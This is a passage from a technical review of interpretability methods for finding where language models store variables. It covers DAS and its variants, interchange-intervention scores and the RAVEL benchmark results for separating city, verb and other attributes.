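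More recent work with held-out pairs shows that DAS can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in written addition, the 1 that moves to the next column when two digits add up to ten or more. The researchers matched their pairs closely, so that the digit before the target column was the same, the carry leaving that column did not change, and the counterfactual answer differed in only one digit. They used a DAS variant that also learns the size of the subspace, and it selected about half of the model's 4,096 dimensions. On 64 held-out pairs, IIA was 1.6% (one success) for a version of the model with only supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% (eight successes) for the fully trained version. These results show that swapping a learned subspace of about two thousand dimensions can't always produce the output the researcher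 wants. The model may still represent the carry at another position or in a form that no single subspace captures.

### A perfect score for the wrong variable

Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the subspaces they had found represented relations. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace, using pairs for which the swap should exchange the identity of a single object or word.

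In the equality network, the second search reached only 0.51, so the subspace for w = x does not seem to contain a separable copy of w. In BERT, it reached 0.97 to 0.98, so the "entailment" subspace splits into one part for the word in the first sentence and another for the word in the second. BERT may store "taxi" and "car" separately at layer 9 and compute the relation between them later.

The original swap could not show this, because copying a stored relation from the source changes the answer in the same way as copying both words from which later layers compute it. The second search is also learned and could also find too much, but it failed in the equality network, so it does not succeed everywhere.

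The same ambiguity appears when the stored variable is the answer itself. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They ran DAS with a separate causal model for each number, for each sum of two numbers, and for the total. Up to layer 4, they found a subspace for each of the three numbers. By layer 11, they found one only for the total. In between, the causal models that stored one number or a sum of two fitted partially, and the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two-number sums. That higher score agrees with how GPT-2 processes text, since the second number's position has access to the first number but not to the third.

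The total, however, had perfect IIA at every layer, including the early ones where the network still represented the numbers separately. Swapping a subspace large enough to hold all three numbers also transfers their sum, whether or not the network has computed it. IIA for the total therefore could not show when the addition happened, but the scores for the other causal models did, because those models predict a mixture of numbers from the base and the source.

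For cities, the corresponding risk is that the "continent" subspace stores the country instead. Replacing "France" with "Japan" also changes the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", so the swap satisfies the DAS loss. In the AND network, q affected the same answer as p, so carrying q over produced errors that training could correct. But the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" does not depend on the language of Paris. A swap can therefore carry Japanese into the activation at "Paris" without affecting the loss, unless training also includes prompts about language, as in RAVEL's multi-task version of DAS.

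### Separating the data from the objective

A comparison between DAS and a probe can change both the data and the objective at once. A probe needs only individual inputs with labels, and is trained to predict those labels from activations. DAS needs pairs of inputs with counterfactual outputs, and is trained to produce those outputs from altered activations. All four combinations of data and objective exist.

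| | Fit labels | Fit outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual inputs | Ordinary linear probe, such as RLAP in RAVEL | LoReFT |
| Paired inputs | Probe on matched sentences, as in CausalGym | DAS |

LoReFT, from *ReFT* (2024), shows what happens to the DAS objective without source inputs. It is a method for adapting a language model to a new task while its weights stay frozen. Its formula is

h_new = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

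where the rows of R span a subspace, as those of W do in DAS. The term Ah + b takes the place of the source activation's coordinates, and training learns A and b along with R. There is no second input and no causal model, only a desired output for each prompt. LoReFT improves models on arithmetic, commonsense questions and instruction following. Since its purpose is to change what a model does, its success on a task is not evidence that the subspace played that role before training. In DAS, the values inside the subspace have to come from a real run of the network, which leaves much less freedom.

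The reverse combination keeps the label objective but uses paired data. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) trained classifiers for the gender and number of nouns on a dataset that included counterfactual versions of its sentences. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues fit their probes to the base sentences and labels of the same minimal pairs on which they train DAS. The probe therefore benefits from the matching too, although each of its training examples is a single sentence, and a difference between the two methods comes mainly from the objective. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly uses one set of film reviews to fit a logistic probe, a difference of means and DAS. Its DAS objective is the average difference between two output scores after the swap instead of cross-entropy.

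In RAVEL, the adversarial probe and DAS differ in both objective and training examples. The probe learns from single prompts with the attribute as the label, while DAS learns from base and source prompts with the counterfactual answer as the label. If DAS isolates a city's continent better, either its objective or the extra information in its training examples could be responsible. Pairing also controls for less here than it does for grammar, because Paris and Tokyo differ in country, language and time zone as well as continent. A fair test of the objective on cities would need to give the probe and DAS examples matched in the same way, for instance by alphabet as in Section 2.

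## Choosing the size, place and form of the subspace

Standard DAS needs a separate training run for every combination of layer, token position and number of dimensions k. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so testing ten positions and five values of k at each layer would take 1,600 runs.

A subspace that is too small can miss part of the attribute, and swapping one that is too large also changes other attributes. Huang and colleagues varied the size from about 1% of the dimensions to about half. Swapping larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more often, but it also changed other attributes more often. Swapping a subspace with as many dimensions as the activation is whole-state patching.

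### Learning the number of dimensions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base value) and 1 (take the source value). For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries b₁ and b₂, coordinate i has the weight

mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

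where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the temperature β sets how gradual the boundary is. With b₁ = 0, b₂ = 300 and β = 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 a weight of 0.27. Moving b₂ changes both weights slightly, so gradient descent can adjust it. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, by which point the weights are practically 1 and 0, and evaluation rounds them.

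The method takes the same inputs as DAS but needs more compute, because any number of coordinates might end up in the swap and it has to train the full rotation.

Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. The researchers compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly but store different intermediate variables:

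| Stored variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The comparisons with the limits fit much better than the other two variables. Successful searches used only 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions for each variable. When a search failed, the boundaries closed until no dimensions were left to swap.

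Wu and colleagues still chose the sites by hand. They searched seven layers at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, with three random starts each. The table gives the best result over all of these. One run used 20,000 training pairs and took about 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The whole study took about two weeks on 16 A100s.

Learning the subspace's size does not by itself keep other attributes out, because the paper's loss is still only the cross-entropy. As with standard DAS, when the pairs are only about continents, the subspace can also include language without increasing the loss.

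### Selecting neurons without a rotation

Differential binary masking also learns how much of the activation to swap, but it keeps the network's own coordinates. It trains one number mᵢ per neuron and swaps according to

h_new = (1 − s) ∘ h_base + s ∘ h_source, with sᵢ = σ(mᵢ/T)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and the temperature T falls during training. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in DAS plus a penalty on m that is meant to keep the selection small. A mask has as many trained numbers as a single DAS direction, far fewer than a full rotation.

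Masking selects individual neurons, so it cannot isolate a variable that lies along a mixture of them. In the AND network from Section 3, a mask can select either neuron, both or neither, and none of these choices scores as well as the correct rotation. On RAVEL, masking scored 52.2% for unseen entities and DAS scored 56.5%.

A mask can also select from features that another method has already found, as *Causal Abstraction* points out. For example, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) trains a mask over the singular vectors of a model's activations, which are perpendicular directions computed without labels. Each direction can combine several neurons, but training only decides which directions to swap. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) trains a mask over a model's components to satisfy several interventions at once, each with its own expected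 effect. Rounding the trained weights to 0 or 1 made little difference, so the partial swaps used in training approximated complete swaps reasonably well.

### Predicting the token position

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, replaced the search over token positions with a second network. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city", together with the target model's activations on the base and source prompts. It then makes two predictions:

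1. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving a base token alone. At evaluation, only one-to-one pairings count.
2. It outputs a vector v, which turns a shared 128-dimensional subspace into one for this concept. If the rows of R span the shared subspace, the rows of R(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv) span the new one. The matrix in brackets is a reflection, so the rows stay perpendicular and keep their length.

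Training uses swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not. A second loss term penalises pairing one source token with several base tokens. The comparison method was multi-task DAS (MDAS), which trains on both kinds of swap but always uses the last token of the entity's name. On Llama3-8B the results were:

| Method | Cities: target attribute changed | Cities: other attributes unchanged | Average of both measures, five entity types |
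|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8% | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| HyperDAS | 70.8% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9% | 90.9% | 76.9% |

The symmetric version uses the same rule to choose the token in the base and in the source. The ordinary version can read the attribute from one token and write it to another. For three-token entities in the cities data, it usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-last. If the network stores a country at one token, reading and writing should both work there, so a gain that depends on using different tokens is weaker evidence about where the country is stored. The gain for cities does not depend on using different tokens, since the symmetric version does slightly better there overall. Its average is low mainly because of verbs, where it changed the target attribute in 42.3% of cases, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary version.

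HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one pass through the training data for the city-country attribute. It used 68 gigabytes of memory to handle all 23 RAVEL attributes together, compared with 110 for MDAS. The researcher still chooses the layer, and Sun and colleagues report that the best layer is between 10 and 15.

A more powerful search has more ways to score well without finding a subspace for the concept. For example, the second network could check which attribute the base prompt asks about and swap only when it matches the target, so the researchers hid that part of the prompt from it. They also found that too strong a penalty on the pairings made the network blend many activations. The blend scored almost perfectly during training but failed completely once the pairings had to be one-to-one. HyperDAS computes v anew for every pair of prompts, so it does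 not return one fixed subspace for "country", although the vectors for one attribute cluster more closely than those for different attributes.

### Matching the source run's output

The methods described so far train a swap to make one answer as probable as possible. Their cross-entropy loss, −log p, keeps falling as the answer's probability p approaches 1, even if the network never gives "Asia" more than 70% on an ordinary prompt. CDAS, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead trains the swap to reproduce the network's whole output distribution on the source input. If the network gives "Asia" 70% on that input, CDAS penalizes a swap that raises it to 99%.

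When DAS trained on the AND network with only the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), cross-entropy favoured an inaccurate direction that raised the output above its normal range. Matching the source run's own output excludes that direction, but swapping along either of two others matches that output exactly. One is the correct direction for p, at 20 degrees. The other is at 45 degrees, and swapping along it copies the sum of the two neurons and therefore the network's entire answer.

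Matching the source's output cannot separate these two directions, because copying the answer reproduces that output on every pair. Separating them requires pairs like the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), where taking p from the source should give "true" but the source run gives "false", so the source's output is the wrong target. This objective also needs the source and base to prompt for the same kind of answer. "Tokyo is a large city" would not work as a source for continents, because the model's next word after it is not a continent.

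### Reading a failed search

Wu and colleagues argue that a perfect IIA identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, and that a failed search does not rule one out. The variable may have a non-linear form, or the researcher may have tested the wrong causal model.

DAS sometimes fails to capture all the relevant information at a site. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the variable that holds the answer to multiple-choice science questions in Google's Gemma-2-2B. At the best layer, whole-state patching reached an IIA of 100%, and DAS reached 94%. The whole activation is itself a subspace, so the 6-point gap must come from the size of the DAS subspace or from its training.

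The arithmetic study from Section 3, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, is a much clearer failure. It used Boundless DAS to swap carries in the written working of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, at two stages of its training. The search covered four layers and two positions, with 1,024 pairs for training and 256 for choosing among the results.

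| | After supervised fine-tuning only | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected answer, pairs used for choosing | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact expected answer, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Too little data could be part of the problem. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, and Wu and colleagues used roughly 20 times as many pairs as this study. But whole-state patching, which cannot overfit, also failed. The study copied the complete activations of the eight tokens before the target column at layer 27, one of the two best layers in a preliminary search. This never produced the expected answer on 64 pairs, and it made the expected digit more probable than the original one in only 42.2% of them.

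Judging by the probe results in the same study, the swaps may have been made in the wrong place. At the last token of the prompt, linear probes predicted the incoming carry with 71% and 74% accuracy at the two training stages, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, accuracy was only 57% and 61%. The swaps were made within the working, where a linear method may have had little to find. If the model has already written the carry down, it can also use the written carry when processing later tokens, whatever happens to the activation at one position. Moving activations along the probe's direction did no better than the swaps. Compared with moving them in random directions, it changed the preference for the expected answer by 0.004 and −0.002 in log-probability, both indistinguishable from zero.

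The causal model could also be wrong, since a network can add correctly without computing a carry as a separate variable. Mueller and colleagues searched for a carry variable in two-digit addition, and the best IIA for DAS was 35% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the Gemma-2 result as chance and the Llama result as a faint sign of success, and suggest that the carry may be absent or non-linear. Only Llama's tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as a single token, which may explain the difference.

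A variable may also be spread over several layers, and a search at one site would miss this. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* that adjusting only a few neurons to make a model perform a task worked clearly better when the neurons came from several layers rather than one.

A successful search can also fail to show which causal model is correct. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models choose a pronoun for "the technician" after a text has called the technician "they" and a customer "she". A model could retrieve the pronoun tied to the technician, repeat the most recent one, or follow a stereotype and choose "he". Boundless DAS found a subspace for all three explanations in each of the six models searched, with best IIAs from 0.60 to 1.00. Some of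 these scores are high only because the explanations often predict the same pronoun. When the researchers froze the rotations and tested them on data that separated the explanations, the recency subspace behaved differently from the other two, but the retrieval and stereotype subspaces behaved much alike.

### Sorting inputs by whether swaps succeed

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a subspace works fairly well everywhere, or perfectly for some inputs and badly for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases in four steps:

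1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace or site, for instance with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if the swap gives the expected output in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model they had trained to compute "(a and b) or c". DAS found a site for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs split into those where "a and b" is false and those where it is true. When it is false, the answer equals c, so a site that stores only c looks as if it stores the answer. The split therefore showed that "a and b" was a missing variable, which DAS then found at another site.

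High agreement inside a group can be uninformative. In the group where "a and b" is true, the answer is always "true", so a swap succeeds whatever the site contains. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' RAVEL example, where an MDAS subspace for language in Llama-3.1-8B had a held-out IIA of only 14.3%. Sorting the cities produced an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace captures a few coarse language clusters. But swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so a swap with no effect could produce much the same groups.

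Their third experiment avoids this problem. The prompt described ten people and what each had done, and ended with a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct stores that person's position in the list. Whole-state patching worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The successful group consisted mostly of questions about the first three people and the last one. Swaps between those positions should change the answer, so success there is real evidence. New inputs selected by a classifier that used only position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by one that used sparse autoencoder features had an IIA of 98%.

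## RAVEL and the training term that protects other attributes

Because the DAS loss covers only the target attribute, a swap meant to change a city's continent may also change its language. RAVEL, the benchmark behind the Paris and Tokyo prompts, measures this leakage by repeating each swap on prompts about the other attributes. Huang and colleagues used it to compare probes, DAS and several other methods on Llama-2-7B. They also introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which penalises leakage during training.

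### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL is short for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models". It covers 23 attributes of five types of entity:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Kept for Llama-2-7B | Model's accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 800 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 600 | 94.3% |
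| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 600 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 400 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 400 | 96.4% |

RAVEL has two kinds of prompts. Attribute prompts end where an attribute's value should follow, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some are ordinary sentences, some are formatted like database entries, and many begin with a worked example about another city. Entity prompts are Wikipedia excerpts that mention the entity without prompting for any attribute. The base input is always an attribute prompt, and the source input can be either kind.

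A swap cannot transfer a fact that the model has not learned. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the entities and prompt templates on which Llama-2-7B was most accurate, counting a latitude or longitude as correct if it was within two degrees. For cities, this left 90 of the 150 templates. The results may not hold for cities on which the model is less accurate.

The benchmark tests generalisation to unseen entities and to unseen contexts. For unseen entities, it uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. For unseen contexts, it splits the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout. A method that memorises facts about individual cities can do well on unseen contexts but not on unseen entities.

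### Scoring a swap

Huang and colleagues give an example in their code repository. The base input is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the source is a text fragment ending in "southern Vancouver". After the swap, the expected answer is "Canada" if the subspace is meant to encode the country, and still "Japan" if it is meant to encode any other attribute. The model continues the source text with "Island", so the swap cannot produce "Canada" by copying the source run's output.

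The benchmark has three scores for an attribute A:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source entity's value of A, on prompts that ask for A.
- Iso is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base entity's value, on prompts that ask for another attribute. It is computed for each of the other attributes and then averaged.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

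The table below scores three invented outcomes of a continent swap with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source.

| Prompt asks for | Expected answer | Partly successful swap | Swap with no effect | Swap that copies everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| Country | France | France | France | Japan |
| Language | French | Japanese | French | Japanese |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 | 49 | 36 |
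| Longitude | 2 | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo |
| **Cause** | | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **Iso** | | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| **Disentangle** | | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A swap that has no effect gets half of the maximum Disentangle score, and so does one that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's. A score near 50 can therefore come from an inactive swap or from one that changes the target attribute about as often as it changes the others. Only the separate Cause and Iso scores distinguish these cases.

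In practice, an inactive swap should score slightly below 50. Iso requires the correct answer, and Llama-2-7B gets about 95% of the selected prompts right, so the Disentangle score would be about 48. It would be higher if many test pairs shared the same value for the target attribute, because the original answer would then count as a success. Such pairs seem to be rare for object size, where one method's swap scored only 2% on Cause even though size has just four possible values. They may be more common for texture, which is either hard or soft, since every method scored at least 29% on Cause there.

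The baseline is higher in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which includes a version of RAVEL with three city attributes. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) tested swaps of randomly chosen subspaces on it. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, these swaps scored 62% for continent, 51% for country and 55% for language. Half of the test pairs are about the target attribute, and a swap that has no effect gets the other half right. If these swaps had no effect, the 62% would mean that the two cities are on the same continent in about a quarter of the pairs about continent, which is plausible with only six continents. A score of 60% would therefore be modestly above the random baseline for country, but not above it for continent.

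### Why DAS accepts leakage, and what MDAS changes

Leakage that does not affect the answer about the target leaves the DAS loss unchanged, and other leakage can lower it. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so later layers may use both "Japan" and "Asia" when completing a prompt about the continent. If they do, copying both makes "Asia" more probable than copying the continent alone.

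Swapping the DAS subspace for continent also changed the time-zone answer in 62% of cases. Some of this may be unavoidable, because most time-zone answers begin with the name of a continent, as in "Europe/Paris". If the model uses the continent to produce that first word, even a perfectly isolated continent swap would change that word.

MDAS adds a term for each of the other attributes. For an entity type with n attributes, the loss for attribute A is

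L(A) = CE(answer about A, source's A) + 1/(n − 1) · Σ CE(answer about A\*, base's A\*)

where both answers are those the model gives after the swap, CE is cross-entropy, and the sum runs over every attribute A\* other than A. For a city's continent, the target has a weight of 1 and the other five attributes have a weight of 1/5 each.

Suppose one continent swap gives "Asia" a probability of 0.9 but lowers "French" to 0.3 and "Europe/Paris" to 0.4, while the correct country, latitude and longitude stay at 0.9. A second swap gives "Asia" only 0.7 but leaves all five other answers at 0.9. Training with DAS favors the first swap, which has a loss of 0.11 compared with 0.36 for the second. Training with MDAS favors the second, which has a loss of 0.46 compared with 0.59 for the first.

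Huang and colleagues added the same term to the masking method from Section 4. Masking then generally worked better without its usual penalty on the number of selected neurons, since a mask that selects many neurons also tends to change other attributes.

The two parts of the MDAS loss are smooth versions of Cause and Iso, weighted equally, as in the Disentangle score. MDAS therefore trains on both of the quantities used to score it, while DAS trains on one and the adversarial linear probe (RLAP, whose objective is in Section 2) trains on neither. Testing on unseen cities or prompts prevents a method from scoring well by memorisation, but it does not remove this advantage. A higher score for MDAS is thus weak evidence that it is better at discovering how a network works. It is stronger evidence that a subspace with the desired effects exists, which a probe's low score cannot rule out.

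### Overall scores

Huang and colleagues made every swap at the last token of the entity's name. They report results from layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. For RLAP, DAS and MDAS, they tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and chose the size with the best Disentangle score on validation data. The probe's subspace therefore also depends partly on swap results, although the probe is not trained on them.

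The overall Disentangle scores average the five entity types:

| Method | Training signal | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement of the activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Labels, to select components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels, to select features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking | Counterfactual answers | 52.2 | 49.8 |
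| DAS | Counterfactual answers | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | Counterfactual answers and leakage | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | Counterfactual answers and leakage | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that changed nothing would score about 48. The probe beats that baseline by only 1 to 3 points, DAS by about 9, and MDAS by 12 to 18. Full replacement scores below the baseline because it transfers the other attributes along with the target. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, do no better.

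The sparse autoencoder's score is also close to that of a swap that does nothing, and for some attributes its swaps had almost no effect. Its swap for a city's language left the other attributes unchanged 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5.0% of the time. Later benchmarks, including *SAEBench* (2025), have used RAVEL to test newer autoencoders.

The averages hide large differences between entity types:

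| Entity type | RLAP, unseen entities | DAS | MDAS | RLAP, unseen contexts | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 48.9 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| Nobel laureate | 55.8 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 46.5 | 69.2 |
| Verb | 41.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| Physical object | 50.6 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Occupation | 46.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

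On unseen entities, cities account for about 60% of MDAS's overall lead over DAS. The two methods are nearly tied on physical objects, and DAS is ahead on verbs. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may not be reliable.

### What the extra term buys for cities

The separate scores for unseen cities show where each method gains and loses. The table also gives a linear probe's accuracy on those cities.

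| Attribute | Probe accuracy | RLAP: Iso | RLAP: Cause | DAS: Iso | DAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 96% | 89.4 | 21.0 | 67.3 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 69.2 |
| Country | 78% | 38.2 | 55.8 | 30.1 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 65.6 |
| Language | 60% | 44.6 | 48.0 | 36.3 | 74.0 | 86.4 | 51.7 |
| Time zone | 68% | 41.1 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| Latitude | 18% | 58.1 | 48.2 | 52.7 | 63.2 | 91.4 | 47.6 |
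| Longitude | 13% | 38.2 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 93.1 | 46.0 |
| Average | | 51.6 | 46.2 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 57.1 |

On average, RLAP and DAS both leave the other attributes unchanged only about half of the time. DAS scores higher overall because it changes the target attribute in 73.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for RLAP. Training on counterfactual answers therefore made the swaps change the target more often without better protecting the other attributes, as one would expect from a loss that only covers the target.

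The extra term in MDAS raises Iso by 38.5 points and lowers Cause by 15.9. Cause falls for all six attributes, by between 11 and 22 points. One explanation is that some directions carry both the target and another attribute, so MDAS must exclude them. Another is that part of DAS's Cause score comes from leakage. If copying the country helped to change the continent, a swap that leaves the country unchanged would change the continent less often. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

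The size of the subspace also affects this trade-off (Section 4), but MDAS can reach high Disentangle scores with only about 4% of the activation's dimensions.

### A good probe can give a poor swap

The probe predicts an unseen city's continent with 96% accuracy, but swapping the continent subspace found by RLAP changes the answer only 21.0% of the time. For longitude, the probe's accuracy is only 13%, but the swap succeeds 54.0% of the time. Across the six attributes, high probe accuracy is not associated with a high Cause score.

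This comparison is limited because the probe accuracies come from layer 7 and the city swaps from layer 16. The prediction tasks also differ in difficulty, since longitude has 317 possible values in the dataset and continent has only six. Subspace size also affects the comparison, because a small subspace transfers less of the activation, and the best RLAP subspaces for easily predicted attributes usually had only 32 or 128 dimensions. RLAP's continent swap was highly selective, with an Iso of 89.4%, so its low Cause score is partly due to the choice of a small subspace.

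However, size cannot be the whole explanation. For continent, the attribute the probe predicted best, RLAP's best Disentangle score was only 55.2, compared with 76.9 for DAS and 80.7 for MDAS. Huang and colleagues would have chosen a larger RLAP subspace if any they tried had given a better balance on the validation data.

Probe accuracy is even less informative on unseen contexts, where it is between 99% and 100% for all 23 attributes. These include the past tense of verbs, for which accuracy is 0% on unseen entities. When the same verbs appear in training and testing, a probe can identify "write" and output the label "wrote" from its training data. For a new verb, it cannot predict a past tense that was never among its training labels. A swap does not have this limitation, because the model produces the answer itself. RLAP's swap for the past tense succeeded for 87.3% of unseen verbs, although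 it also changed most of their other attributes.

### Where the ranking changes

On Nobel laureates in unseen contexts, RLAP scored 60.1 and DAS scored 46.5, slightly below the score of an inactive swap. About 70% of the gap between RLAP and DAS comes from the award year and the birth year, where RLAP did better mainly because its swaps were almost inactive. They changed the target less than 1% of the time and left roughly nine in ten other answers unchanged. DAS did much worse on the birth year, changing the target in 7.5% of cases and leaving the other attributes unchanged in only 13.9%.

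The result for the laureate's field is better evidence in favour of the probe. RLAP changed the field in 67.3% of cases and left the other attributes unchanged in 77.7%, so the probe found an effective and fairly selective subspace without training on swaps. DAS changed the field more often, in 82.3% of cases, but preserved the other attributes in only 30.2%. MDAS did better than RLAP on both measures, changing the field in 72.0% of cases and preserving the other attributes in 90.2%.

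The results on verbs show how the extra term in MDAS can fail. On unseen verbs, MDAS scored 49.5 and DAS 51.8. The MDAS swaps did almost nothing to these verbs. They preserved the other attributes in 90.2% of cases (Iso) but changed the target in only 8.8% (Cause). For the past tense, MDAS had a Cause of 1.2%. DAS reached 92.0%, but its Iso was 11.9%, so its swap replaced nearly everything about the verb.

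A likely reason is that a verb's forms depend on which verb it is. A swap that changes "wrote" into "spoke" has to give later layers the information that the verb is "speak", and the same information changes "writes" into "speaks". If the activation stores only the verb's identity and later layers compute the requested form, no subspace for the past tense alone exists at this site, and an almost inactive swap gives the lowest achievable MDAS loss.

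The MDAS subspace for language that Li and colleagues tested in Section 4 also rarely produced the expected answer. They had sampled training pairs about language five times as often as pairs about other attributes, so too little weight on the target does not seem to explain the low score. In Huang and colleagues' results for unseen contexts, the MDAS swap for language changed the language in only 20.0% of cases (Cause) but left other attributes unchanged in 90.3% (Iso). The DAS swap changed the language in 54.0% of cases, but its Iso was only 27.7%.

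### The pairs that no method separated

A city's country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods in the study, and so were its latitude and longitude. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS on one attribute of a pair, swapping the resulting subspace also changed the other. MDAS reduced this leakage but did not eliminate it. Language and continent could be separated, even though knowing a city's continent also helps predict its language.

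Iso can hide leakage of this kind because it averages over the five other attributes. A latitude swap that always changed the longitude and nothing else would still have an Iso of 80%. The MDAS swap for latitude has an Iso of 91.4%, which is a total loss of 43 percentage points across the five attributes. If all of that loss fell on longitude, the swap would change longitude in 43% of cases. Researchers need a separate score for each pair of attributes to find such leakage.

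The five methods have different objectives but perform poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty may come from the network. A strong correlation in the data doesn't obviously explain the difficulty with latitude and longitude, because Huang and colleagues chose this pair as less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone. Sun and colleagues also found that HyperDAS learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude in Llama3-8B. The model may store a city's location as a whole and select one coordinate only when the prompt requires it.

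How well attributes can be separated also depends on the layer. For the country subspace that MDAS found in Llama-2-7B, Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, but Iso rose from about 50% there to 80% at layer 16. Since the method and training signal were the same at both layers, this suggests that the network itself represents the attributes more separately at layer 16.

MIB also tests DAS on country and language, in two other models. It trains DAS to agree with the causal model, so some answers must change and others must stay the same. This makes it closer to MDAS than to RAVEL's original DAS. The table combines the DAS results from Mueller and colleagues with the random subspaces that Muratore and Mathis tested, both at the best layer. The last column gives the share of the gap between the random score and 100% that DAS closed.

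| Model and attribute | Random subspace | DAS | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 62% | 85% | 61% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 51% | 67% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 55% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 62% | 83% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 51% | 64% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57% | 70% | 30% |

Country looks only slightly harder than language after accounting for the random baseline, although the gap in raw scores is larger. DAS achieved about a third of the possible gain over that baseline for each, and more than half for continent. This is consistent with country and language interfering with each other in several models.

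But the methods also share assumptions that could cause the same failures. All five supervised methods in the original study swap part of one activation, at one layer and at the last token of the city's name. Separate information about language could be at another token, spread over several layers or stored in a non-linear form. HyperDAS, which chooses the token positions itself, scored higher than MDAS on both Cause and Iso for cities, so some of the trade-off between them may come from the choice of site.

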